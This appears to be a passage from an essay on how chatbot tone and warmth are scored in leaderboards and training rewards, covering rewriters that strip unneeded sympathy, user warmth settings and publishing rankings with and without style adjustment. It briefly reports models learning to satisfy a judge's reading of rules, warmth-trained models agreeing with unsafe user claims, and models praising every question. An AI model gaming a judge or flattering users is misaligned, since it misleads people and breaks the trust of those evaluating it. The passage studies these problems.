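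With separate scores, whoever writes the rules for manner decides what counts as good manners, and anyone who later combines the two scores must choose how much weight manner gets. *FIGS* advises against using its judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of the rules instead of treating people well.

A rewriter could remove only what the context does not call for, keeping the condolence for the bereaved user and deleting it for the programmer. The rewriting model, guided by whoever wrote its prompt, would then be making value judgments in thousands of small decisions that few people will ever check. These decisions can go wrong. When Shi and colleagues told models not to add unnecessary warmth, some applied the instruction so strictly that their answers to mental-health questions suffered.

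Deciding when to keep sympathy is harder when few users need it. Suppose 2 percent of questions call for sympathy, every answer contains some, and the rewriter classifies 90 percent of questions of each kind correctly. It would keep the sympathy in 11.6 percent of answers, and only about one in six of those would need it. It would also delete the sympathy for one in ten of the people who did need it. An evaluator could reduce these deletions by telling the rewriter to keep sympathy whenever it is unsure, but more unneeded sympathy would then remain in the scored answers.

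People's tastes in tone differ so much that there is a good case for letting each user choose how much weight it gets. ChatGPT already offers settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, as Caoui mentions. A leaderboard could offer a similar control and reorder the models to match each user's choice. Users would then decide for themselves, but only among the options the company defines.

A warmth setting should change a chatbot's tone, not how readily it agrees with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained for warmth may be more likely to say that old rice is safe to eat, which is not what someone who asks for a warmer chatbot wants. If the setting relies on reward models to recognize the chosen style, the results from *RMGAP* suggest that it will often fail. A person's general preference also may not fit a particular day. A programmer who turned warmth off last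 year may need it now if their mother has just died.

The easiest remedy to adopt is publishing both rankings, with and without the style adjustment, as Arena does for text, because it requires no agreement about how much style should count. Readers can choose the ranking that fits their purpose. The publisher still decides which features count as style and which ranking appears first, and many readers will never look at the other one.

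Readers also can't tell from two rankings whether a model's warmth is appropriate. A model that ranks higher when style counts may be good at comforting people, or it may praise every question it gets. Two rankings don't help with training either, because the developer needs a single reward for each answer and has to choose how much weight to give style, even if that weight is zero.
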